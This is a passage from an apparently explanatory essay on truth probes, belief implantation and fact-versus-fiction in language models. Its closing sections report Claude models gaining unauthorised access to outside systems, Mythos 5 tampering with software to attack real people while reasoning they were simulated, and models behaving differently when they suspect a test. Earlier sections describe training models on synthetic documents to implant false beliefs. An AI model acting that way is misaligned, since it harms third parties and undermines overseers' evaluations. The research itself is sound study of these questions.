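The first term, consistency, is zero when the two numbers add up to 1. A probe could achieve that by answering 0.5 to everything, so the second term, confidence, pushes one of the two numbers towards zero. If the probe gives 0.9 and 0.2, the terms are 0.01 and 0.04, for a total of 0.05. If it gives 0.5 twice, the total is 0.25. The formula doesn't use the right answer, so the method needs no labels. For the same reason, the penalty doesn't determine which end of the scale means "true", and Burns and colleagues counted whichever reading gave the higher accuracy.

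Averaged over five models and ten sets of questions, the method was right 71.2% of the time, against 67.2% for the models' own answers. A probe trained with labels reached 83.7%. Burns and colleagues also put wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt. One model's accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, but the method still reached 83.8% on that model. The unusual format may have caused the drop, since correctly answered questions had a similar effect on the models. The result therefore doesn't clearly show that the method recovered knowledge the model wasn't using.

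Farquhar, Varma and colleagues proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023) that properties other than truth can also minimize the penalty. Suppose p⁺ is 1 and p⁻ is 0 for every question with some yes-or-no property, such as mentioning an animal, and the reverse for every other question. Each pair adds up to 1 and contains a zero, so the penalty is zero. A probe that detects mentions of animals therefore scores as well as a perfect truth detector. The proof doesn't guarantee that a simple probe can compute every such property, but experiments showed that it can compute some that differ from truth.

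Farquhar and colleagues randomly added either "Banana" or "Shed" to the end of prompts containing film reviews. The probes' accuracy on whether the review was positive fell to 50%, the level of guessing, and many of them sorted the prompts perfectly by the added word. In a more realistic experiment, the prompt mentioned that someone called Alice thought the review was positive or negative, and the probes learned Alice's opinion. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) explains that subtracting the averages removes the most prominent difference between the two versions, but the next most prominent difference need not be truth.

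The Alice result is a problem for any method based on logical consistency, because a character's opinions can also be consistent. If a language model has learned to predict many writers, its activations may represent several writers' beliefs, and consistency alone can't show which set of beliefs, if any, is the model's own. Farquhar and colleagues expect later label-free methods to have the same problem.

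### From the average false sentence to the average true one

Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, went back to using labelled sentences, which they built from simple templates about cities, Spanish words and the sizes of numbers. They included negated versions of some and kept to facts that the models had very likely learned. The models were from LLaMA-2, a family of open language models with 7, 13 or 70 billion parameters (adjustable numbers, mostly weights).

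To find out where to look for a signal of truth, Marks and Tegmark gave a model the sentence "The city of Chicago is in Canada" and asked whether it was true. They then replaced the activations at one position and layer with those from the same prompt about Toronto, and repeated this for every position and layer. Replacing the activations at the end of the sentence, including the full stop, moved the model's answer towards "TRUE", so they trained their probes on activations from there.

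Their preferred probe needs only subtraction. In an invented example, suppose that an activation consisted of just two numbers. The first rises when a statement is true, and both rise when the place is well known:

| Statement | Activation |
|---|---|
| Edinburgh is in Scotland | (4, 3) |
| Auchtermuchty is in Scotland | (2, 1) |
| Edinburgh is in Wales | (2, 3) |
| Auchtermuchty is in Wales | (0, 1) |

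The activations for the true statements average (3, 2), and those for the false ones average (1, 2). The difference, (2, 0), is the candidate truth direction. Adding it to the activation for "Auchtermuchty is in Wales" gives (2, 1), which is the activation for "Auchtermuchty is in Scotland".

Logistic regression, the standard method of training a probe, would look for the direction that leaves the widest gap between the two groups. Here that direction is (1, −1), so the probe subtracts the second number from the first. Both true statements score 1 and both false ones −1, so it classifies all four correctly. But adding (1, −1) to "Auchtermuchty is in Wales" gives (1, 0), which matches none of the sentences. A probe can therefore sort statements very well without finding the direction along which truth changes the activations. The difference of means finds that direction, but it gives the true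 statement "Auchtermuchty is in Scotland" and the false statement "Edinburgh is in Wales" the same score. Marks and Tegmark therefore add a statistical correction when they classify sentences like those used in training.

The probes transferred to other subjects. In the two larger models, probes trained only on number comparisons, such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four", classified Spanish translations as true or false with more than 95% accuracy. The two sets of statements have little in common except that some in each are true.

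Marks and Tegmark also tested whether the probes were merely detecting probable text. After "The city of Paris is not in", the 70-billion-parameter model assigns "France" the highest probability of any country, although it makes the sentence false. Truth and probability had a correlation of −0.63 across the negated city sentences and 0.85 across the plain ones. A probe trained to separate likely from unlikely endings of ordinary text did worse than chance on some of the sets where truth and probability diverge. A probe that works on both plain and negated sentences must be using something other than probability.

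They then tried to make the models treat false statements as true. The prompt contained two Spanish translations labeled true or false, followed by a third without a label. While the model processed the third, they added a truth direction to its activations. They scored the effect on a scale from 0, meaning no change, to 1, meaning the model endorsed false translations as confidently as correct ones. The direction computed by difference of means from city sentences and their negations scored 0.85 in the 13-billion-parameter model and 0.81 in the largest. The direction found by logistic regression scored 0.33 and 0.61 in the same models.

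The intervention is good evidence that the models use the direction the probe found, but weaker evidence that this direction represents truth. The direction taken from likely and unlikely text scored 0.70 and 0.68 in the same experiment. Marks and Tegmark suggest that this is because true Spanish translations are nearly always probable text (the correlation is 0.95), though they list the result among their unanswered questions. The transfer to negated sentences is stronger evidence than the intervention that the probe found something other than plausibility.

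### What "not" does to a probe

Marks and Tegmark had included negated sentences because of a failure that the philosophers Levinstein and Herrmann reported in 2023. A set of earlier probes classified plain statements well but did not work on the same statements with "not" added. A probe trained only on plain statements might be detecting that Paris and France are associated, which makes "Paris is in France" true but "Paris is not in France" false.

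Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler proposed an explanation in 2024, which Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, describe and test again. It involves two directions. One, g, separates true from false whatever the grammar. The other, d, separates them one way in plain sentences and the opposite way in negated ones. Let τ be +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let p be +1 for a plain statement and −1 for a negated one. The part of the activation that depends on truth is then roughly

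τg + τpd

For plain statements this equals τ(g + d), so a probe trained on them learns the direction g + d. For negated statements it equals τ(g − d). If g and d are at right angles, the probe gives a negated statement the score τ(|g|² − |d|²). The probe therefore classifies negated statements correctly if g is longer than d, incorrectly if d is longer, and at chance if they are equally long. Training on both plain and negated statements makes it possible to separate g from d. According to *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), a probe built by Bürger and colleagues reached 94% accuracy on clear truths and lies, using layer 12 activations from Llama-3-8B.

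In a similar model with 32 layers, Poulis and colleagues found that the balance between the two directions shifts across layers. Between layers 4 and 10, a probe trained on plain city sentences misclassified almost all the negated ones. At layer 7, the direction that depends on grammar explained about 38% of the truth-related variation in the activations, and the general one about 10%. At layer 12, each explained about a third. In later layers, the general direction dominated and the probe classified negated sentences well. The model seems to represent the association between Paris and France first, and the effect of "not" on the sentence only later. An early-layer probe can therefore score almost perfectly on plain statements without having found a representation of truth.

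### Statements that are neither true nor false

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad, whose own probe has a third option, "neither", object to probes that allow only two answers. Even after they modified several two-way probes to let them abstain, the probes often confidently classified sentences with invented names, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate", as true or false. They also object that the labels reflect real geography, whereas a model may never have learned anything about, say, Bissau. Their third objection is to reading only the last token. "The city of Riga is in" has no truth value until the next word is added, and nothing guarantees that the model carries the information forward to the full stop.

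Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad's own probe examines every token. It combines three classifiers, each of which separates one class of statement (true, false or "neither") from the rest. It can return a set of labels rather than a single one, calibrated to include the right label at a chosen rate. They tested it on 16 models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, using statements about cities, medicines and word meanings. The probe classified statements better than the two-way probes and transferred better between subjects.

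Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad also found that the "true" direction was not the opposite of the "false" direction. The two would have been exact opposites if the models had placed invented statements halfway along a line from false to true. So invented statements must differ from the others in some further way, and the obvious candidate is unfamiliarity. A classifier trained on invented names like Staakess might just be detecting made-up words. The researchers accept that invented names are only a stand-in for information a model lacks. A real village too small to appear in the training text would be a harder test, because its name would look ordinary.

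Dies and colleagues compared invented statements with fictional ones, which are also untrue of the real world but much more familiar. They trained this kind of probe to accept only true statements, then retrained it with either the fictional or the invented statements also counted as true, and checked how many true statements it stopped accepting. The typical losses were small for both groups, at under 2% for cities, 4% for medicines and 8% for word meanings. They also tested the models directly with prompts that began with 100 fictional or invented statements and then asked whether a true statement was true, false or neither. For cities, the typical model stopped accepting 27% of the true statements it had previously accepted when the prompt began with fictional statements, and just over half when it began with invented ones.

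The two tests measure different things, which helps explain the gap between their results. Retraining a probe doesn't change the model, so the low figures show only that true statements are easy to separate from both fiction and nonsense in the activations. The longer prompt changes what the model is processing. After a hundred lines about cities that don't exist, the model may answer "neither" because that answer fits that kind of document, as the many-writers view would predict. The statements that models stopped treating as true were often obscure or ambiguous, such as one placing Lima in the United States (there is a Lima in Ohio). Familiarity seems to affect how likely a model is to keep treating a true statement as true. But truth probes must detect more than familiarity, since "Edinburgh is in Wales" contains names as familiar as those in "Edinburgh is in Scotland".

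### After training on falsehoods

If the signal reflects what a model has learned, false training data might damage it. *What Happens When You Train Models on False Facts?*, a post on a discussion forum, describes a small experiment with two Llama-3 models. The experimenter trained them on tens of thousands of generated documents that treated a false claim as true. One set gave bad baking advice, such as using frozen butter in cake batter. Another announced an invented dwarf planet, and a third stated that the answers to sums depend on where you are. The experimenter then used a difference-of-means probe, trained on Spanish translations, to score 40 unrelated statements, such as "Shakespeare wrote The Hunger Games".

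In the 8-billion-parameter model, true statements had an average score of 0.90 before this training and false ones 0.02, a gap of 0.88. The gap fell to 0.78 after the baking documents, 0.73 after the planet documents and 0.67 after the arithmetic documents. In the 3-billion-parameter model it fell by 0.08 on average. Training a new probe afterwards didn't restore the gap, so the activations for true and false statements had themselves become harder to separate with a linear boundary.

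The post concludes that exposure to false facts specifically reduces the separation, but the controls only partly support this. Travel-booking dialogues and ordinary assistant conversations did not change the separation, but a set of genuine maths problems reduced it to 0.75, almost as much as the false documents did on average. Heavy training on any unusual material may be enough to reduce it. With 40 test statements and two small models, the experiment is too small to show whether false material has an additional effect.

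### Four standards for belief

Even a reliable truth signal might not amount to a belief. We could test whether a person thinks rain is more likely than snow by letting them choose between a dollar if it rains and a dollar if it snows. This test doesn't carry over to a language model, which can't collect the money. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) therefore looks at internal states, and proposes four standards that a state should meet before we call it belief-like: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. A state can meet each standard to a greater or lesser degree.

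Accuracy means that the state should usually be right about things the model could be expected to know. The evidence for this is strong for simple facts but weaker for statements that take several steps to check. Poulis and colleagues measure how often a probe scores a random true statement above a random false one, where 0.5 is chance. Probes score almost 1 on plain city sentences. But on statements such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by five cities, even a probe trained on that kind of statement reaches only 0.82. Part of the shortfall may come from the model, which might not have counted the German cities by the time it reaches the full stop.

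A coherent truth signal should follow the rules of logic. If it marks a statement as true, it should mark the negation as false, and it should mark "A and B" as true only when it marks both A and B as true. In the later layers, probes trained on single facts also work on negations and pairs of facts, so the signal meets this standard in simple cases. Burns and colleagues trained their probes to be consistent, so that consistency is not evidence of a coherent truth signal. A probe that detects something unrelated to truth, such as the word "banana", can pass the same consistency test.

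The newer results are most mixed on uniformity, the requirement that one signal work across subjects and settings. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, tested a 70-billion-parameter model on truths of definition, fact, logic, fiction and ethics. A probe trained on any one of the five worked well on the others, but the probes failed on flattery. They scored about 0.55 on science questions where the model changed its answer after a user claimed expertise and favored a different answer. They did no better when the prompt called for a dishonest character.

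The model may still have a general truth signal despite that failure. When Ying and colleagues trained one probe on all the kinds of data together, it did well on every kind. They conclude that the model has truth directions of many degrees of generality, and that a probe trained on one subject picks up a mixture of them. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) likewise reports that one probe can fail while another linear probe can still read the truth. A probe trained only on a model that is following instructions can't distinguish the truth from the answer the model was told to give. In practice, finding the general direction may require examples of the same kind of falsehood one hopes to catch.

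Post-training seems to make the flattery problem worse. Probes trained on facts, fiction, logic and definitions scored 0.74 on flattering answers from the 70-billion-parameter model before post-training and 0.62 after it. If human raters liked being agreed with, post-training would have rewarded agreement as well as accuracy. That could explain the drop, which might surprise those who expect post-training to give internal states the function of tracking truth.

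In *Did you lie?*, Cooney (2026) tested four lie detectors, two of them probes, on 31 open models with between 2 billion and a trillion parameters. When a prompt had induced the lie, all four worked better on more capable models. Cooney also tested them on 13 models trained to hold hidden beliefs that contradicted what they said. Both probes and a detector based on output probabilities did much worse on these models. The fourth detector, which used the models' written reasoning, remained strong, but it had an advantage because Cooney had used that reasoning to verify the hidden beliefs. Cooney concludes that current detectors can't support confident claims about what a model believes.

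The last standard, use, requires the model to draw on the state when it produces output. Marks and Tegmark's interventions meet it for one task, judging whether a statement is true. A model might compute truth when asked for it and ignore it otherwise, so ordinary sentences are a better test. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad shifted the activations just before the final word, after text such as "The city of Riga is in", and compared the effects on the right word and a random one. Shifts along their own "true" direction and the one from Bürger and colleagues' method each favoured the right word by about 0.4 on a standardised scale. Shifts along the difference-of-means direction favoured it by 0.16.

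Ying and colleagues got a less encouraging result with an 8-billion-parameter model and factual questions. Most directions specific to one subject made the right answer slightly more probable relative to a wrong one, by about 5% on average, while the general direction made it about 7% less probable. They suggest that the general direction may be a blend of more specific ones, readable by a probe but not used by the model. If so, different signals best meet the standards of uniformity and use, and it would be misleading to speak of a single belief state inside the model.

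### Truth or common opinion

We can rule out that truth probes detect only probable text or familiar names, but it is much harder to rule out that they detect common opinion. Marks and Tegmark acknowledge that their simple, uncontroversial statements can't separate truth from what people commonly believe, since a signal for what most writers would agree with would pass the same tests.

Arithmetic provides some evidence that the signal covers more than claims a model has read. Poulis and colleagues trained a probe only on sums with one operation, such as "37 + 15 = 52", and applied it to statements about cities, where it scored 0.96. The models can't have relied on having read each of those sums, so they presumably worked some of them out, and they represented the truth of the results in much the same way as the truth of facts about cities. But the probe did much worse on sums with two or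 three operations. The models were small, with at most 9 billion parameters, and the signal may extend to longer calculations in larger ones.

Ying and colleagues' probes group "Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor" with "Water boils at 100°C at sea level". The signal these statements share can't be agreement with the real world, since Mordor doesn't exist. It looks more like agreement with what the model has learned about the subject. Other probes can be trained to tell fictional statements from true ones, but a probe that detects truth in this broad sense doesn't by itself show which statements are true of the real world.

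The most likely interpretation is that language models carry a signal, or a family of related signals, for whether a statement fits what they have learned and can easily infer. This tracks truth well where the training text is reliable, as it is for most of geography. Line 4 of the sceptical argument is that nothing inside a model compares what is represented with what is real. That claim is then too strong if it means that no internal state separates true statements from false ones, but it may still be right if the comparison has to be with the world rather than with an accepted account of it.

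To tell whether a probe detects truth or common opinion, popular myths would be a better test than more sentences about cities. Researchers could train a probe on statements about city locations and sums, then see how it classifies "people use only 10% of their brains".

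## Whether language models separate the real from the fictional

A probe that groups "Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor" with facts about boiling water does not show whether the model treats Mordor as a real place. Training gives models plenty of opportunity to confuse fact with fiction. About a third of the roughly 170,000 books used to train Meta's LLaMA were fiction, according to an analysis by Alex Reisner in The Atlantic, cited by Roland and So (2026) in *Generative AI & Fictionality*. Researchers have therefore tested separately whether models register what can happen, what exists, and what somebody merely supposes.

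### Possible, impossible and nonsensical events

One clue that a text is fictional is that it describes things that can't happen. In *Is This Just Fantasy?*, Lepori, Hu and colleagues (2025) asked whether models' activations distinguish four kinds of event. For example, chilling a drink with ice is probable, chilling it with snow is improbable, and chilling it with fire is impossible. Chilling it "using yesterday" is nonsense, because yesterday isn't the kind of thing anyone could use.

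Earlier researchers had compared the probabilities that models assign to whole sentences, but these also depend on factors such as word choice. Lepori and colleagues instead used pairs of sentences that differ only in the category of event they describe, such as baking a cake inside a freezer and baking one inside a sigh. For each pair of categories, they averaged the differences between the two sentences' activations to get a direction, much like Marks and Tegmark's truth direction. To classify a new pair, they checked which sentence's activations lay further along that direction.

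The researchers also tested the directions on three other collections of sentences, some of which were designed to mislead. "The laptop bought the teacher" contains the same words as "The teacher bought the laptop", so a method that registers only which words occur together could not tell the two apart. In models with at least 2 billion parameters, the directions did as well as sentence probability or much better. They were less reliable in smaller models. During the training of one 7-billion-parameter model, nonsense became distinguishable first, and improbable events became distinguishable from impossible ones last. Young children also find this distinction difficult.

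Lepori and colleagues then used each sentence's position along three of the directions to predict how many people would call the event possible. The table compares some of their results for Gemma-2-9B, an open model from Google, with a prediction based on sentence probability.

| Event | People who said "possible" | Predicted from activations | Predicted from sentence probability |
|---|---|---|---|
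| Cleaning a car | 100% | 99% | 70% |
| Cleaning a road | 97% | 94% | 62% |
| Cleaning a cloud | 5% | 9% | 57% |
| Staying awake for five hours | 100% | 94% | 59% |
| Staying awake for five days | 53% | 67% | 63% |
| Staying awake for five years | 5% | 25% | 60% |

The activations also reflect the disagreement about staying awake for five days. Lepori and colleagues report preliminary evidence that adding these directions to the activations changes the text a model writes, so the information may affect output.

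Whether an event is possible is still only a rough guide to whether it happened. Sherlock Holmes lighting a pipe is an ordinary event, as is nearly everything in a realistic novel, and newspapers report improbable events because they happened. A model could use these directions to identify a flying broomstick as fictional, but they wouldn't help it tell a fictional detective from a real one.

### Hogwarts, Eton and the Ondari River

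Sutradhar and Roger tested existence more directly. For each name e, they used their real-or-fictional question to calculate

p(e) = P("real") / (P("real") + P("fictional"))

from the probabilities of the next word. They averaged the result over three wordings of the question and three sets of standing instructions. Each of 24 famous fictional names had a real partner of the same type, so they compared Hogwarts with Eton College, and Winterfell, a castle in *Game of Thrones*, with Edinburgh Castle. Another 24 pairs matched invented names with real ones, such as the Ondari River with the Irrawaddy. The separation score is the average p(e) of the real things minus the average p(e) of the others, so 1 is perfect and 0 means that the model can't tell them apart.

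Qwen3-8B, a small open model, scored 0.992 on famous fiction and 0.938 on invented names. Familiarity can't explain both results, because the average p(e) was below 0.01 for both groups even though Hogwarts is much more familiar than the Ondari River. The real names paired with the invented ones averaged 0.946, even though they include the spice asafoetida and the small English settlement of Ravenglass, so the model wasn't simply rejecting obscure names.

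These scores don't show that the distinction affects anything else a model writes, because the question mentions the distinction. Many articles call Hogwarts "fictional", and a model could have stored that word as one more fact about the name.

### Teaching a model something false

Sutradhar and Roger used the test to look for side effects of belief implantation, in which researchers train a model on thousands of generated documents that treat a false claim as true. They made 25 versions of Qwen3-8B, each with a different implanted claim. On average, the separation score for famous fiction fell only slightly, to 0.925, but the score for invented names fell to 0.620. The models were still confident about real things, but the average p(e) of the invented things rose from 0.008 to 0.343.

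The model may therefore answer "fictional" for two different reasons. It has learned that Hogwarts is fictional, and training on documents about something else doesn't remove that knowledge. It has learned nothing about the Ondari River, so its answer can only rest on the name being unknown. Training on thousands of documents that confidently describe some other nonexistent thing as real could well make the model less likely to infer that an unknown name is fictional.

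Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, measured how deeply models hold implanted false claims. They implanted 24 such claims in Llama 3.3 70B, one at a time, by training it on 40,000 documents per claim mixed with as many ordinary web pages. Some claims concerned events after the model's original training data ended, and others were absurd, such as the claim that gravity weakens with the cube of distance. Another claim was that cakes should bake at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F. They asked the model to estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how quickly ovens wear out, to see whether it would use the false temperature without being reminded of it.

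Models generally used the implanted claims in indirect tasks like this one. They also mostly kept to the claims when told they had been trained on something false, and through four rounds of argument with another model. Models given a claim only in the prompt also gave answers that fitted it, but they often abandoned it when challenged. Even after training, models easily gave up absurd claims. The model trained on the false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, but called it false when asked to criticise a text that stated it.

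Slocum and colleagues also checked whether a model represents implanted claims differently from genuine knowledge. They implanted 20 false and 20 true claims in one smaller model and trained probes to separate true from false, testing each probe on a subject left out of its training. The probes caught most of the implanted falsehoods but missed all those about events after the original training data ended, and three of the five about plausible events shortly before that. The researchers examined one probe and found that it relied partly on features that also respond to hypothetical scenarios. This could mean that the model represents some implanted claims as hypothetical. But the generated documents contained unusually many words expressing surprise, so the probe may have detected their style instead.

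### Signs of doubt

Sutradhar and Roger looked for doubt using the Jacobian lens, which estimates which words an activation in a middle layer makes the model more likely to output. At each position, they took the top ten words and counted terms such as "false" and "mistaken", in English or Chinese. In the original Qwen3-8B, the count averaged 0.534 across the middle layers at the end of a false claim in the prompt, compared with 0.007 at the end of a true one. The model had not been asked whether the claims were true, so it seems to register falsehood without being told to check for it.

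Implantation removed this reaction for the implanted claim. In the models trained on a single claim, the count was 0.006 for that claim and 0.324 for claims implanted in the other models. A model could therefore stop showing signs of doubt about one falsehood while still often showing them about others.

Sutradhar and Roger also trained one model to accept any claim placed in a marked slot at the start of its prompt. The training documents covered roughly a thousand claims, and each came after its own claim in the slot. After training, the count for false claims in the slot was 0.013, about the same as for true ones, even though none of these claims had appeared in the training documents. When the original model agreed with a claim in the slot, it usually cited the prompt as its source. The trained model more often presented the claim as its own knowledge, and sometimes invented supporting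 details.

These low counts are hard to interpret because the training also weakened the reaction elsewhere. For plainly false statements outside the slot, the count was 1.74 in the original model and just over 0.3 in the trained ones. The model may treat claims in the slot as true, or it may have become less responsive to falsehood overall and learned to ignore it completely in the slot. Still, models with lower counts were more likely to hold on to a claim when a user objected twice. Across claims within a single model, however, this relation appeared only after an extra round of reinforcement learning that rewarded the model for using a claim without mentioning its source.

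### Learning from a document labelled false

Training can make a language model accept claims from documents it would recognise as untrustworthy, which a person wouldn't normally do. Slocum and colleagues added a notice to every training document stating that the text was synthetic and meant to make a model believe something false. In another version, the notice also listed which parts were false. Models easily recognised that these documents were untrustworthy when asked, but still took up the claims when trained on them. The notices made a clear difference only to the absurd claims.

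Models can also recognise such documents without a notice. The original Llama model rated the documents on most subjects as highly synthetic, but still learned from them. After training, models rated the documents about their own implanted claim as more realistic than the original model had, apparently because the new belief had changed how they judged the evidence for it. In some cases they rated these documents as more realistic than ordinary web pages.

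This supports the sceptics on one point. A trained model may be able to tell a forgery from a reliable report, but training raises the probability of whatever text comes next, without using this ability to decide what the model should learn. Slocum and colleagues leave open whether the model fails to detect a false claim during training, or detects it and learns it anyway.

Models don't learn that Hogwarts exists from novels, probably in part because other texts describe it as fictional. Another possible reason is that a school of magic conflicts with much of what the model has learned elsewhere, since the notices worked only for claims that conflict with basic knowledge. If this second reason is right, realistic fiction should cause more confusion than fantasy. A good test would be a novel that adds a plausible but imaginary street to Edinburgh.

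Slocum and colleagues found one kind of label that worked on every type of claim. They trained a model on conversations that began with an instruction stating that the claim was false and telling the model to pretend it was true. When they later removed the instruction, the model didn't assert the claim. They suggest that the training had changed how the model plays a part without changing its ordinary answers. The same instruction was less effective at the top of documents, where it fully blocked only the absurd claims.

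### Playing Darwin

If pretending protects a model's ordinary answers, a model that plays a mistaken character might keep its own view of the facts. The one-world and many-writers views make different predictions about this. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, tested it with ten historical figures, including Charles Darwin and Ada Lovelace, and five general types from the past, such as a Victorian spiritualist. For each character, they generated 120 false statements that people of the time would have believed, such as "The luminiferous aether transmits light waves", and another 120 on similar topics that the character would have rejected.

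Researchers used several methods to get Llama 3.3 70B to take on the characters. In one, they fine-tuned the model on 300 answers in the character's voice, and it then identified itself as the character in 98.4% of answers. They also used truth probes, scaled so that the average false statement scores 0 and the average true one scores 1. Fine-tuning raised the scores of the character's false beliefs by only 0.05.

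The models' behaviour was consistent with this. The researchers had each model assert one of the character's false beliefs, then replied, "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." The fine-tuned models maintained only 14.2% of these beliefs, compared with 64.9% of statements that were both true and accepted at the time. They often withdrew the claim but stayed in character, so a model playing Darwin would concede the point and continue to answer as Darwin.

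Sturgeon and colleagues compared this with emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as giving harmful medical advice, makes a model behave badly in unrelated conversations. In a Llama model trained this way, false statements that denied historical atrocities or endorsed the people responsible moved up by 0.28. The model also defended 56% of the false statements in a wider set. The figures of 0.05 and 0.28 can't be compared directly because they concern different statements. However, the misaligned models still showed a larger shift than characters trained with the same method and amount of data.

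The results of more thorough character training fell in between. The researchers wrote a short description of each character's outlook, trained the model to answer accordingly, and then trained it on descriptions of itself that it had written in character. The character's false beliefs moved up by 0.12, and the model defended 62% of them. It also denied modern truths much more often than the original model did.

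After fine-tuning, the characters' false beliefs scored 0.43 on average, against 0.86 for true statements accepted at the time. If playing Darwin meant adopting his beliefs for the length of the scene, the aether should have scored about as high as the facts he had right. The model seems to keep its own account of the world available while playing a character, which counts against the view that a model favours no particular account.

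Role-play lowered the probe's scores generally, but less for falsehoods the character believed than for other falsehoods. This held for all 15 characters, with both prompting and fine-tuning. A plainly false statement also wouldn't score 0.43, although the role-play accounts for little of that score.

It is less clear whose account the model favours. Llama 3.3 70B had been post-trained, so the account could belong to the Assistant character that persona selection describes, and the underlying network might still have no preference. Repeating the experiment on a base model would help settle this. The experiment also can't separate truth from majority opinion, because most recent writers accept modern science.

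Slocum and colleagues got a result that seems to conflict with this one. When they used a prompt to persuade Llama 3.3 70B of a false claim, ordinary truth probes often classified the claim as true and the correct version as false. The difference may be that Slocum and colleagues argued for a particular claim in their prompts, whereas Sturgeon and colleagues described a character and left the model to work out what that character would think. The truth signal may respond more readily to claims asserted in a prompt than to what a character would believe. If so, a probe reading taken after a persuasive prompt is poor evidence of what the model would treat as true without it.

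### What a user believes and what is so

To keep track of a character's beliefs, a model must separate what the character thinks from what is true. It must do the same with the people it talks to, and it can fail even in the simplest case. *Language Models Cannot Reliably Distinguish Belief from Knowledge and Fact* (Suzgun et al., 2025, Nature Machine Intelligence) tested models with prompts of the form "I believe that X. Do I believe that X?" The correct answer is "yes" whether or not X is true, but even capable models answered "no" more often when X was false.

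Newer models still make this mistake. Nguyen and Salim (2026), in *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts*, tested ten open models on 500 true and 500 false claims. Four of the models were from the Qwen 3.5 family, released in 2026. In prompts with the verb "believe", the models were right 28 percentage points less often when the claim was false. The study did not include closed models such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, so it doesn't show whether the most capable current systems have the same problem.

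The gap depended heavily on the wording. The models did 50 points better on true claims than on false ones with "I vaguely remember that X" and 49 points better with "I am certain that X", but 14 points worse with "I seriously doubt that X". Nguyen and Salim attribute this to the models answering whether X is true instead of whether the user believes it. This fits the reversal, since a model that answers based on whether X is true will tend to answer that the user doesn't doubt a true claim.

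The models' written reasoning supports this explanation. In about 43% of a sample of answers, the reasoning consisted mainly of checking the claim. When the claim was false, those answers were right 25% of the time, compared with 76% for the rest. To find out whether the checking caused the errors, Nguyen and Salim added an instruction not to fact-check. Across four expressions of belief, accuracy on false claims rose from 48% to 81%. An instruction to fact-check lowered it to 37%.

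In one model, Llama 3.1 8B, they also reduced attention from the answer to the claim. Accuracy on false claims rose from 59% to 71%, while the model remained almost as good at judging whether the claims were true. The intervention had little or no benefit in most of the other models, so it identifies a cause only in Llama 3.1 8B.

These models can evidently represent a user's belief, because a single instruction restores most of the correct answers. Their mistake is also odd for a system that is supposed to be indifferent to truth, like a bullshitter in Frankfurt's sense. Such a system would have no reason to bring up whether the claim is true, yet the claim's truth affects the models' answers to a question on which it has no bearing.

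### Suspecting a test

Some recent models also consider whether their own situation is real. Developers often test models in invented scenarios, for example by giving a model access to a fictional company's email and watching for misconduct. A model in such a scenario may write that it could be a test.

A language model can learn from its training data that Hogwarts is fictional, but no document there describes the conversation it is in now. To judge whether that conversation is real or a test, it has to rely on details such as an implausible company name or a temptation that seems too convenient. It can therefore mistake a test for a real situation, or the reverse.

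A model that flags most tests as possible tests may still be poor at distinguishing them from real tasks. Suppose that it flags 90% of tests but also 45% of real tasks. A flag then only doubles the odds that a task is a test. If one task in a hundred is a test, a flag raises the probability from 1% to about 2%. To find out how well a model distinguishes the two, researchers also need to measure how often it flags tasks in real use.

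Models seem to act differently when they suspect they are being tested. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), cheema, a contributor to the forum LessWrong, discusses figures from Anthropic's report on its model Claude Mythos 5.2. Investigators used interpretability tools to look for internal signs that the model was treating a situation as a test. In 43% of the transcripts from an automated audit, a judging model connected these signs to a choice that Mythos 5.2 made. The figure for Claude Opus 5.5 was 36%. Here a judgement about reality influences behaviour without anyone asking for that judgement, which the real-or-fictional test does not show. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little idea of how large the influence is, or whether it makes the model behave better or worse.

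Mistaking reality for a test has already had consequences. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. The models' instructions falsely described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the open internet. To recognise that the systems were real, the models would have had to notice that the evidence contradicted their instructions.

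Another incident is harder to blame on the instructions. The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, was running a security test when Claude Mythos 5, an earlier model, tried to attack real people unconnected to the task by tampering with software that others rely on. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulations in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. They found that the model often reasoned that its targets were simulated, and that its justifications were invalid.

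Sutradhar and Roger may have found an example of the opposite error, in which a model takes fiction to be real. They placed a version of Qwen3.6-27B in a fictional company, where it learned from emails that an executive planned to shut it down and was having an affair. Every run was a test, but the model said so in only 5 of 120. It may have had suspicions that it didn't write down, so this doesn't prove that it took the company to be real.

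Better judgement about what is real might not have prevented the attacks. Järviniemi and colleagues found that Mythos 5 frequently attacked even in situations where it answered, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people.

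## Whether models use what they know to check what they say

A model can make a correct judgement and fail to act on it, as Claude Mythos 5 did in its attacks, and the same could happen with judgements about truth. A model might have an internal signal that marks "Edinburgh is in Wales" as false and still write the sentence, because the signal doesn't affect its choice of words.

A model could check that sentence against what it has learned about Edinburgh. It could also check it against what it was about to say, which would expose the word "Wales" if somebody else had inserted it. Or it could look at a map on the web. These checks catch different mistakes. If a model had wrongly learned that Edinburgh is in Wales, only the map would reveal the mistake.

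### Asking a model to mark its own answers

The simplest way to look for a check against stored knowledge is to ask the model whether its own answer is true. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) did this in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, with language models of up to 52 billion parameters. They had a model answer a question such as "Who was the first president of the United States?", then put the question and the answer into a new prompt and asked whether the proposed answer was (A) true or (B) false. The probability the model gives to "(A)", which they call P(True), is its estimate of how likely its answer is to be right.

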